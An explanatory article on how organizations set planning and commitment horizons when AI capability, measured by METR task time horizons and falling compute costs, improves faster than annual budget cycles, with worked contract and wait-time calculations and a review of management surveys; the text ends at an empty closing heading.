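# Planning horizons in organizations when technology changes faster than budget cycles

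## What a planning horizon is, and how AI's pace compares with budget cycles

In October 2025, a company setting its 2026 budget could buy AI models that completed about half of software tasks that take a skilled person roughly three and a half hours. By early March 2026, two months into the budget year, the best model on the same test had the same success rate on tasks of about twelve hours. Both estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the October estimate, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) discusses the March one.

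Organizations mostly plan their spending on a calendar. A company typically sets its budget each autumn for the year that starts in January. Public bodies need longer, and the US Defense Department's process takes about two years. Choosing a planning horizon means deciding how far ahead such decisions should reach and how firmly they should bind. Prices, exchange rates and demand have always shifted after budgets were approved, but they go up and down, so some of the errors cancel. AI ability has so far only improved, and steadily enough that a planner can estimate roughly how outdated an October assumption will be by the following summer.

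### Four terms and one software contract

Planning involves four lengths of time that people often confuse. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a plan looks. The *commitment horizon* is how long the plan's money, contracts or promises are binding, and it is often shorter than the planning horizon. The *review interval* is the time between chances to change the plan. The *lead time* is the time from a decision to its result, such as the delivery of a system or the opening of a data center.

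An ordinary purchase has a planning horizon, a commitment horizon, a lead time and a review interval. Suppose a company with 300 customer-service staff decides in October 2026 to put new help-desk software into its 2027 budget. In January it signs a three-year contract at $1,000 per person per year, or $300,000 a year and $900,000 in all. The managers who chose the software compared costs over five years, because moving records and habits to a new system is too expensive to do often, so their planning horizon is five years. The commitment horizon is three years, because the company owes the fee for that long. Connecting the software to the old records and training the staff takes until September 2027, a lead time of eleven months from the decision. The company revises its budget every October, so its review interval is twelve months.

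By the October 2027 review, the staff have used the software for about a month. If a rival supplier then offers an AI agent that answers most customer questions unaided, the company can refuse to buy extras from its present supplier, but it still owes $600,000 for 2028 and 2029 because its commitment extends beyond its annual budget. A clause allowing the company to leave at the end of each year would cut the commitment horizon to one year without changing the five-year plan, though the supplier would probably charge for it.

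Usage-based pricing shortens the commitment further, because a customer who pays by the unit can stop next month. *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) reported that this pricing has replaced fixed licenses for AI and has driven up what companies spend. Paying by use also makes the yearly budget figure a guess, and sometimes a bad one. Uber put a monthly cap on each employee's AI use after running through its budget in four months (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). By October 2026, according to *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026), consulting firms had moved from asking whether AI works to asking whether their clients can sustain the bill.

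### How fast AI is moving

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), gives the best current figure for AI's pace. It found that the task time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. On a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

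The name invites confusion. A planning horizon is a stretch of calendar, while a task time horizon is a measure of AI ability, expressed as an amount of human work: the length, in skilled-human time, of the tasks a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it because scores on ordinary AI tests say little about what a model can do in practice. METR's procedure, which it sets out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve is a two-parameter logistic function, which can be written

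p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the task time horizon. At t = H the chance is exactly one half.

A 27-hour task time horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours or plans 27 hours ahead. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Nor does the figure mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, which METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

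In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling every seven months over the years 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 revision kept that long-run figure but put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is therefore roughly twice the long-run pace, though not the fastest METR has published. The difference between 89 and 110 days may not mean much, since replacing the old task set with the new one alone moved the since-2024 estimate from 109 days to 89.

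With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over m months is a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The table shows this growth over three typical intervals in the budget calendar, alongside growth at the older seven-month doubling time.

| Time | What it corresponds to | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | From approval in early October to the start of the budget year; also one quarter between reviews | about 1.8 times | about 1.3 times |
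| 15 months | From approval in early October to the end of the budget year | about 18 times | about 4.4 times |
| 24 months | A two-year public budget process | about 100 times | about 11 times |

Even on the slower trend, the models available at the end of a budget year have several times the task time horizon of those available when the budget was planned. The effect of a small error in the doubling time also grows with the length of the plan. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a 10 percent error in either direction turns the 15-month multiple of 18 into anything from 14 to 25, and the 24-month multiple of 100 into anything from 67 to 170. The same error makes little difference over a single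 quarter.

Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for GPT-5, the model behind the October figure of three and a half hours, runs from about two hours to eight. For Claude Opus 4.6, the twelve-hour model of the following March, it runs from 5.3 hours to 66. The two ranges overlap, so the jump between autumn and spring may have been a good deal smaller or larger than the estimates suggest. The uncertainty comes partly from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that its set of about 230 tasks contained none over 30 hours, and that the estimates could often be off by a factor of two in either direction.

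Forecasters who work with these numbers daily also have trouble predicting them. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the best task time horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, she thought the guess was much too low. By November the best public models stood at up to 27 hours. That makes the January guess look rather good, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the November tasks are new and harder. A company that had rewritten its plan in March because of her revision might have overshot.

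### What the growth figures leave out

None of the multiples in the table measures money. In a January note on the limits of the method (METR, 2026), one of its main developers argued that doubling the task time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more work. According to the same note, OpenAI tested models on software jobs with a known price and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success on it, a result the developer could not explain.

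Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour the relation between length and difficulty is close to regular, so this matters less for current models, whose horizons are far longer. Very long horizons are harder to interpret. Taken literally, 27 hours in November 2026 becomes about 490 hours fifteen months later, or twelve working weeks. Most jobs that take a person twelve weeks involve other people, but METR noted in January that every task in its set is self-contained.

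METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. Task time horizons for work that requires reading a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If those horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail software's by 19 to 24 months, about the length of a two-year budget process. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. Models are also weak at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline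 above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

The sharpest criticism concerns real work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform on the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour assignments without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these data with the benchmark trend. He calculated that, at 80 percent reliability, the trend implied a task time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would put the internal figure at about 12 minutes. His 26.7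 hours is a conversion from a composite index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, but the conversion would have to be wildly wrong to explain all of it. Agents are getting noticeably better at assignments that take a person a few hours, but nowhere near eighteenfold in a budget year.

Planners can best use the 3.6-month doubling to judge how quickly the facts behind an AI purchase go out of date. It is a poor guide to how much more the purchase will be worth. Most of what an organization buys has no such doubling time. Salaries, rent and vehicles make up far more of a typical budget than AI does, and an annual plan suits them about as well as it did ten years ago.

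### Why budgets have cycles, and four ways to plan

A company could drop the annual cycle and make each decision as it comes up, but few do, for good reasons. A budget gives the finance department control, because it can tell that a team has overspent only if someone set a figure beforehand. Coordination matters at least as much in a large organization. The sales department should not hire for a product that the factory has no money to make, and the simplest way to prevent this is for both to plan at the same time, on the same assumptions. Accountability matters most in government, where a legislature's approval gives officials the right to spend. The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so an official who could change the plan at will would be taking that decision away from Congress. Shareholders hold managers to a budget more loosely,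 but they too need a promise to compare with the result.

Any way of planning for fast-changing technology has to leave enough of this in place. Four ways are common. A *fixed multi-year plan* sets spending or duties for several years and allows changes only through a formal process. Managers revise a *rolling plan* at regular intervals, moving its end date forward each time, and only the nearest part is binding. In *scenario planning*, managers test a decision against several possible futures instead of one forecast. The help-desk buyers, for example, might have asked how a three-year contract would look if AI agents took over half the customer questions, or hardly any. A *trigger-based commitment* is a promise to take a stated action when someone observes a stated condition, whatever the date. The same buyers might have promised to reopen the contract as soon as an AI agent could settle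 a given share of their customers' questions in a trial.

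## How to calculate when a plan is too long

The help-desk company signed for three years. Whether that is too long depends on how fast the alternatives improve and how much of the plan the company can still change after signing. Both can go into a calculation, and the best-known version is in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999), by five researchers at the University of Arizona's observatory. The paper began as something of a joke, but its mathematics is sound. It compares two choices for a scientist with a very long computation to run: buying a computer at once, or taking time off first and buying a faster one later.

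### When waiting finishes the job sooner

They started from Moore's Law, in the form that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles every 18 months. Write T for the doubling time and N for the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today. A scientist who waits s months gets a machine 2^(s/T) times as fast, on which the job takes N × 2^(−s/T) months. Counted from today, the job ends after

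F(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/T)

months. Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. At the very beginning of the wait, the second term shrinks by N × (ln 2)/T months for each month that passes. Waiting pays if that is more than one, which means if

N > T / ln 2.

With T = 18, the limit is 26 months. The scientist should start any shorter job immediately and delay any longer one. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the best wait, (T/ln 2) × ln(N ln 2/T), after which the job takes exactly T/ln 2 on the new machine, whatever its original size. For example, the scientist should wait a year before starting a 41.2-month job, which then takes 26 months and ends about three months sooner than if it had started at once. Waiting too long adds little delay. A 40-month job finishes at about the same time whether the scientist starts it today or waits 25 months.

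The wait ends if the amount of work stays fixed, because better machines shorten the job until it reaches the limit. A team that makes its project more ambitious each time the technology improves can keep its length above the limit indefinitely and never begin.

If T is 3.6 months, METR's doubling time for AI, the limit drops to about 5.2 months. But T should be the time it takes for the speed of work to double. METR measures the length of tasks a model can manage, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long does not finish a given task in half the time. Prices are closer to what the formula requires. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. For a buyer with a fixed monthly budget, a tenfold annual fall doubles monthly output every 3.6 months, so the limit is again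 about 5.2 months. A fivefold fall gives a limit of about 7.5 months.

Only the part of a job that the technology speeds up counts against the limit. Suppose the help-desk company needs eleven months to get its software working. Moving the old records takes four months, which better AI would shorten, and training and testing take seven, which it would not. Waiting saves nothing on the seven months, and four is below the limit, so the company should start now. Similarly, much of a data center's long lead time is construction, which better AI would not speed up.

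### The longest training run

Training a large AI model is a natural case for the formula, since a developer may keep thousands of chips busy for months before there is a finished model to sell. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned the scientist's problem around. Their developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline D, and chooses the date S on which to buy the chips and start. Buying later gets more computing per dollar, which grows as e^(gS), but leaves less time to use it. By the deadline, each dollar has bought an amount of computing proportional to

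e^(gS) × (D − S).

The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(D − S) − 1], which is zero when D − S = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous yearly rate of progress. If technology improves x-fold a year, g is ln x. If it doubles every T years, g is (ln 2)/T and the best run lasts T/ln 2 years, which matches the beach result.

Considering only hardware progress in 2022 (g = 0.281), the longest run worth starting was about three and a half years. Algorithms also improve, so a developer who waits can start with better ones. Including algorithmic progress, estimated mainly from computer vision as a 44-fold gain in seven years, lowered the limit to 1.2 years. Adding the growth in developers' budgets lowered it to 6.5 months. The introduction to Epoch's report still gives a limit of under three months for this last case, apparently left over from an error that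 Epoch corrected in 2023.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35 a year for computing per dollar, which multiply to 4.05. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, and 12 months divided by 1.40 is 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch left out budget growth this time, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

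In early December 2026 the published figure was still 8.6 months, although Epoch's researchers had already produced higher estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6 times a year. Multiplying by 1.35 for hardware gives 8.1 times a year, and a limit of 5.7 months.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

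Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Developers seldom disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks go out of date within a year or two, so researchers have to infer the rate indirectly. Ho and colleagues first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single ability score for each model. They then assumed that

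ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the return on more computing and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since those share their algorithms. Averaged over three generations of Meta's Llama models, k came to 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

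Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone gives progress of about 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 about 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust but could not explain away. Their full range runs from no progress to 50 times a year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9.

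Other estimates vary about as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the computing needed halves every six to eight months, which is a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's personal best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho's figure is meant to include the later stages of training, which most estimates leave out.

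Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they count different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that algorithms improve by only about 1.6 times a year if the training data and model size stay fixed. Better data accounts for much of the remaining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly data collections and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, and attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to the data and a 3.7-fold gain to the recipes. They acknowledge that the gain from data may be smaller for large models, which have more room for mediocre text.

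*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, about 60× a year. The estimate applies to matching a level of ability that another model has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading partly because a later developer can train on the output of a stronger model. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

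The table puts five of these rates into Epoch's formula, with hardware improving 1.35 times a year throughout.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6 times | 15.6 months |
| Epoch AI, the published limit | 3 times | 8.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 5.7 months |
| Ho's best guess in 2026, from Epoch AI | 10 times | 4.6 months |
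| Catching up with an existing model | 60 times | 2.7 months |

The limit depends on the logarithm of the rate, so it varies much less than the estimates of the rate do. A twentyfold increase, from 3 to 60 times a year, shortens the limit by a factor of about three. Even the slowest rate in the table gives a limit well short of the two years the Pentagon spends on a budget.

This calculation assumes that progress is smooth, and in 2026 it may not have been. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's record of 13 models' pretraining loss, which has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later, reinforcement-learning stage of its training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).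 A pseudonymous forum writer, gw (2026), objected in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research results at once. gw offered this as the default explanation but did not claim to have proved it. If gw is right, a planner who put the 2026 slope into the formula would get a limit that is much too short. An average over several years is safer because the formula cannot account for a backlog.

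### Developers did not reason this way

In 2023 students in a mentorship program with Epoch compared the training-run model with developers' actual runs. They started with 746 runs but could use only 95, mostly because the records of the others did not include the run's length. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That was longer than the model's strictest limit, which was 5.4 months using estimates from the time, but shorter than all the looser limits, the lowest of which was 9.1 months.

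The reasoning behind the limits did much worse. Developers who timed their purchases as the model describes would use the latest chips, but the average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and got about half as much computing per dollar. Longer runs got more computing per dollar, even among the largest and most expensive runs, so developers could have gained by training for longer but chose not to. The students pointed out that new chips appear only every year or two, so a developer who postpones a run by two months will usually buy the same chip. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told them that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. The students concluded with more than 95 percent confidence that developers don't decide the way the model describes.

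Epoch conceded much of this in its reply. It said developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but that an upper bound of about a year should still roughly hold while progress stays fast. Few runs had come near that bound, so the data could hardly have disproved it. Epoch's later analysis found that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is really 5.7 months, the same trend would have reached it in early 2026. Yet gw wrote in November that outside estimates of the largest runs are usually three to four months. The race to release could be keeping runs short even if the formula has no influence.

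### Plans that can change midway

The beach calculation and the training-run limit both apply to work that produces nothing until it ends, teaches nobody anything along the way, and cannot switch to better technology once begun. Few business plans are like that. Help-desk software answers customers from its first month, so a company that waits half a year for a better version loses half a year of answers, which the better version has to make up for. Its staff also lose half a year of learning which questions the software gets wrong.

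The ban on switching matters most to the result. Suppose a team can move its work to the newest technology at any moment, free of charge. Its speed after u months is 2^(u/T), and by month t it has completed

(T/ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

months' worth of work at today's speed. Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives a finishing time of (T/ln 2) × ln(1 + N ln 2/T). For any N this is less than N, and it is also less than the finishing time after the best possible wait. The team should always start today, and the limit disappears.

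A job that would take twelve months on today's technology shows how much the freedom to switch is worth when T is 3.6 months.

| What the team does | Months until the job is done |
|---|---|
| Starts now and keeps today's technology | 12.0 |
| Waits 4.4 months, then starts and keeps that technology | 9.5 |
| Starts now and switches once, after 4.5 months | 7.7 |
| Starts now and always uses the newest technology | 6.2 |

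Switching once achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving. Switching always takes some time, but even if it stopped work for a month, the job would take 8.7 months, still less than with the best wait. A two-month stoppage would eliminate the advantage.

T/ln 2 limits how long an organization can be locked into a technology, which is closer to its commitment horizon than to its planning horizon. A five-year plan is well within the limit if the company can replace its tools every few months, while a one-year project that depends on today's model throughout may exceed it.

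Often only part of a plan can change, and then the limit on its length loosens only in part. Sevilla and colleagues calculated the limit for a developer who can add new chips during a training run. If only chips improved, rising budgets would no longer be a reason to wait, and the limit would return to the three and a half years set by hardware progress alone. But a run may have to keep the algorithms it started with. In May 2026 they added a case with replaceable chips and fixed algorithms, and the limit was 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 when the developer can replace neither. If most progress comes from data, as Patel and Han found for small models, the true limit may be longer still, because a developer can in principle improve the text that a run has not yet reached.

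### What it is worth to be able to leave

The beach calculation also assumes that progress is certain. A company choosing between a long contract and a short one seldom knows whether something better will appear. This uncertainty gives a short commitment additional value, because the company can decide later, when it knows more. The standard account of this idea, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the chance to postpone an irreversible investment as an option with a price, much like a financial option.

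A supplier offers a two-year contract at 100 a year. One-year contracts cost 115. With probability p, a substitute that does the same work for 40 comes on the market after the first year. Leaving interest aside, the long contract costs 200 whatever happens. The short one costs 115 in the first year and then either 40 or another 115, so on average

115 + 40p + 115(1 − p) = 230 − 75p.

This is less than 200 when p is greater than 0.4. A company that thinks the substitute is as likely as not should pay the higher price, even though half the time it will have spent 30 more than it needed to.

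The threshold depends on the contract terms. If the one-year price is 105 instead of 115, a probability of about 0.15 is enough to justify the short contract. If moving to the substitute costs a one-off 30 in retraining and transferred records, the substitute costs 70 in total and the probability must exceed two-thirds, which is why companies with awkward old systems can sensibly sign longer contracts than their competitors. A longer term lowers the threshold. Over three years at the original prices, with the same chance each year that the substitute arrives and stays, one-year contracts cost less on average once that chance is above about 0.22, because an early arrival saves money in both the second and third years. Suppliers know this, and usually offer a bigger discount for the third year.

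The same calculation gives the value of an exit clause. The right to leave the two-year contract after the first year saves 60 if the substitute appears and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 60p. At p = 0.4 that is 24, which equals the average extra cost of buying one year at a time.

A substitute price of 40 is a cautious assumption for a company that buys raw access to a model, since the estimate in *The Price of Progress* implies that a service that costs 100 today would cost between 10 and 20 a year from now. It is much more optimistic for finished software, because a large part of the price covers support, security checks and connections to other systems, which do not get cheaper nearly as fast. The example also assumes the company can renew at 115 if no substitute turns up. Where supply is short, the renewal price can rise, and a long contract then protects the buyer. At a renewal price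 of 150, the short contract is the better choice only if p is above about 0.6.

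## Whether organizations really shorten their plans

The contract arithmetic favors shorter commitments when a better substitute is likely, but it gives a company no reason to stop looking five years ahead. Management researchers have mostly tested a looser prediction, that firms in unpredictable environments make shorter plans, and for a long time they had little data to test it with. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, noted that the competitiveness debates of the 1980s centered on how far ahead American companies planned, yet hardly anyone had direct evidence of this. More evidence exists now, but the evidence on AI is the weakest part of it.

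### The older studies disagree

The prediction that firms shorten their plans in unstable surroundings comes from contingency theory, the view that the best way to run a firm depends on its circumstances. The strategy scholar Robert Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, reviewed the early tests before adding his own study. Two of those tests, by Lindsay and Rue (1980) and by Javidan (1984) in *The impact of environmental uncertainty on long‐range planning practices*, found no link between the length of a firm's plans and the stability of its surroundings.

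Javidan studied US savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgage loans, during a period of extreme uncertainty for their industry. He found that the effect of uncertainty on long-range planning depended strongly on how top managers interpreted events. A manager who thinks change is unforeseeable has little reason to plan far ahead, while one who sees it as a threat to the firm's survival may plan more than before. These reactions can cancel out in a sample that contains both, which could explain the lack of an overall link between uncertainty and planning.

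Studies of larger companies came closer to the prediction. *Design of Strategic Planning Systems in Large Corporations* (Masoud, 1986) used questionnaires from 174 firms, 43.5 percent of those approached, and found that unpredictable change influenced their planning horizons. *Strategic planning in large US corporations* (Kukalis, 1988) reported a trend towards slightly shorter planning periods among 174 manufacturers, utilities and insurers. The identical count suggests that both studies may use the same questionnaires, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

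Kukalis (1991), in *Determinants of Strategic Planning Systems in Large Organizations*, examined 115 large manufacturers and found shorter plans in unpredictable, innovative markets. He measured a firm's flexibility by its planning horizon and by how often it reviewed its plans, and firms in more complex environments were more flexible on both measures. A firm can therefore respond to uncertainty without shortening its plan, for example by keeping a five-year plan and reviewing it every quarter. A study that recorded only the length of the plan would miss this change.

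### Eight oil companies that stopped forecasting

Oil companies had better reason than most to shorten their plans. The price of crude roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and fell by about half in 1986. Grant did case studies of the planning systems at eight of the world's largest oil companies to see what had changed since the end of the 1970s. The companies had once based their plans on forecasts, but they stopped relying on them because price changes had made them wrong too often.

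They still planned, and most wrote plans of four to five years. That is short for an industry in which a big offshore field can take most of a decade to develop and then produce for several decades. Shell, Texaco and the French company Elf handled the mismatch by planning on two levels. They kept a medium-term plan of ordinary length, and they also looked much further ahead in qualitative terms, committing little or no money at that level. Shell used scenarios for its long view. All three deliberately kept their planning horizon far longer than their commitment horizon.

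Grant called the overall pattern "planned emergence". The business divisions worked out their own strategies, while head office issued guidelines and set demanding performance targets, and the planning system kept the divisions consistent with one another. This kind of plan remains useful when its forecast is wrong, because managers who promised a certain return must still explain any shortfall after the oil price has changed. Grant found that the systems helped the companies adapt but produced little innovation, and that the analysis behind them was not very sophisticated.

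Eight companies in one industry can show how a two-level system works, but not how common it is. Oil prices also recover, so a company that kept a thirty-year oil field through the low prices of the late 1980s had better reason to be patient than one tied to an outdated AI tool.

### Planners who forecast less, and finance chiefs who trust forecasts less

Interviews and questionnaires depend on what managers remember and choose to report. *Strategic Planners in More Turbulent Times* (Whittington, Yakis-Douglas and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by using job advertisements for strategic planners from 1960 to 2003, which record what companies wanted at the time. It compares these with advertisements for marketing jobs to separate changes in planning from general changes in how companies describe managers. As business conditions grew more turbulent, employers put less weight on forecasting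 and economic analysis, and planners' jobs became less centralized. These changes were clearest in comparison with marketing jobs.

Whittington and colleagues treat forecasting as a sign of how far ahead a planner's job reached. That inference calls for caution, because the oil companies dropped forecasts but kept plans of four to five years. The advertisements are good evidence that companies lost faith in prediction, but weaker evidence that plans got shorter.

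*Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) drew on surveys of thousands of chief financial officers over many years. On average, they considered the information in their companies' plans reliable only two years ahead, and they reported that this horizon had shrunk. Graham thinks growing uncertainty is the likely cause. He gave the address in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI did not cause the decline. Any study that finds shorter horizons today has to allow for a decline that was already under way.

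Companies still make long-term investments, as Graham points out, but their projections become less reliable the further out they go, which pushes them towards shorter projects. The push can come through the rules for approving spending, even when the written plan still looks ten years ahead. Many firms, especially small ones, rely on the payback method, which counts the years until a project has returned its cost and ignores whatever it earns afterwards. Companies also demand returns far above what their capital costs them. If a company pays 8 percent for money but requires 15 percent from a project, it values $100 due in ten years at about $25 instead of $46.

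These rules change very slowly. Required returns have moved only a little in 35 years, although interest rates fell a long way. Graham interprets the high requirements as slack that protects a company when its forecasts fail. Such slack also lets a company put off changing its plans. If companies respond to AI as slowly, a survey from 2025 or 2026 would show only the start of the response.

Better forecasts would remove part of the reason to shorten plans, but companies have trouble producing them. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, found that firms' forecasts were biased, overconfident and wrong in predictable ways, especially in smaller firms. They tested four remedies in randomized trials. Better use of data and stronger incentives modestly improved accuracy in the same survey round. Training and encouraging managers to think through contingencies had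 no measurable effect. No remedy improved forecasts in later rounds.

### What the AI-era surveys measure

Most of the recent figures about AI and planning come from firms that advise companies. The largest survey, by the research and advisory company Gartner, covered 2,501 chief information officers and technology executives in May and June 2025. According to Gartner's *Strategic Pivots Will Define the CIO’s Agenda in 2026*, 94 percent of chief information officers expected major changes to their plans and outcomes within 24 months, but only 18 percent reprioritized their work outside the regular planning calendar.

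The 94 percent figure is not very surprising. Most IT departments set a new budget every year, so they have at least one chance to change the plan within two years, and even in a stable industry few executives would expect no major change in that time. The 18 percent figure is more informative. If both figures describe the same group of people, at least 76 percent expected major changes and still kept planning by the calendar. On the same page, Gartner calls annual and quarterly planning cycles obsolete, but most of its respondents had not given them up.

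Gartner also reports that the 18 percent in the off-cycle group are 24 percent more likely to be top performers. That is a small difference. If one in five of the other executives is a top performer, about one in four of the off-cycle group is. The cause could easily run the other way, since an executive with a good record finds it easier to get money moved in the middle of a year. Gartner reports similar advantages for its other recommendations, 25 percent for pursuing financial results relentlessly and 51 percent for managing geopolitical risk. Gartner sells advice on all three, so it has an interest in such results, and executives' answers about themselves cannot establish whether the advice works.

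The evidence for much shorter cycles is weaker. Constellation Research's *So long, annual IT budget. Hello, 6 month IT budget* claims that the twelve-month budget process no longer exists and that companies now work in six-month periods. Its source is a discussion at the firm's own 2025 conference, held under rules that kept the companies anonymous, and the article does not give the number of companies involved. It also quotes an executive who expected the "official" 2026 budget to rise on paper and fall in practice, so at least that company still had an annual budget.

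CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported the view of the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton that cycles of six to eight weeks were replacing multiyear projects. Tony Dinola, a principal at the firm, was describing its clients, which had hired consultants to help them change their technology. These companies install software for one use, check whether it pays, and then decide on the next. This shortens the time between reviews, but the companies may still have a multiyear goal for the whole system. Dinola did not claim they had stopped buying software that takes years to install fully.

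Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds* reported that only 19 percent of public-company directors say their boards run scenario exercises on five-year assumptions. *Are Short-Term Pressures Compromising Long-Term Planning?* (Morrison, 2026) put the share at 25 percent for private companies. The 19 percent figure is weak evidence for the Corporate Board Member article's claim that the five-year plan is "under siege", because a board can approve a five-year plan without running a scenario exercise, and the article gives no earlier figure to show a fall. In the same survey, 71 percent of public-company directors said their boards hold dedicated sessions on long-term strategy.

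The directors' survey describes a real shortening of plans, from ten years to between three and five, but it happened long ago. John Ritchie, a former technology finance chief who sits on several boards, mainly blames AI for the difficulty of planning further ahead. Other directors blamed tariffs, regulation and shareholders. The Long Term Stock Exchange, which helped run the survey, exists to promote long-term investing, so it has an interest in publicizing short-termism.

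Shareholder pressure is a serious rival explanation for short plans, and it predates large language models. After the 2008 financial crisis, McKinsey and Canada's national pension fund surveyed executives and directors for a study published by FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing. In the survey, 79 percent felt the most pressure to deliver results within two years. While 73 percent thought their companies should plan at least three years ahead, only just over half said their management did.

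Advisers also don't agree that AI is the main cause today. In June 2026 Consultancy.uk's *Half of businesses neglect long-term planning in 'age of agility'* reported a study by the accounting firm Menzies and pointed to the Iran war, rising costs and political instability. It mentions technology mostly as something businesses buy to stay agile. Egon Zehnder's *Balancing the Near and Far*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,200 CEOs, quotes a chief executive who dated the change to the pandemic and said the company could look two to three years ahead before then.

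### Looking far and binding briefly

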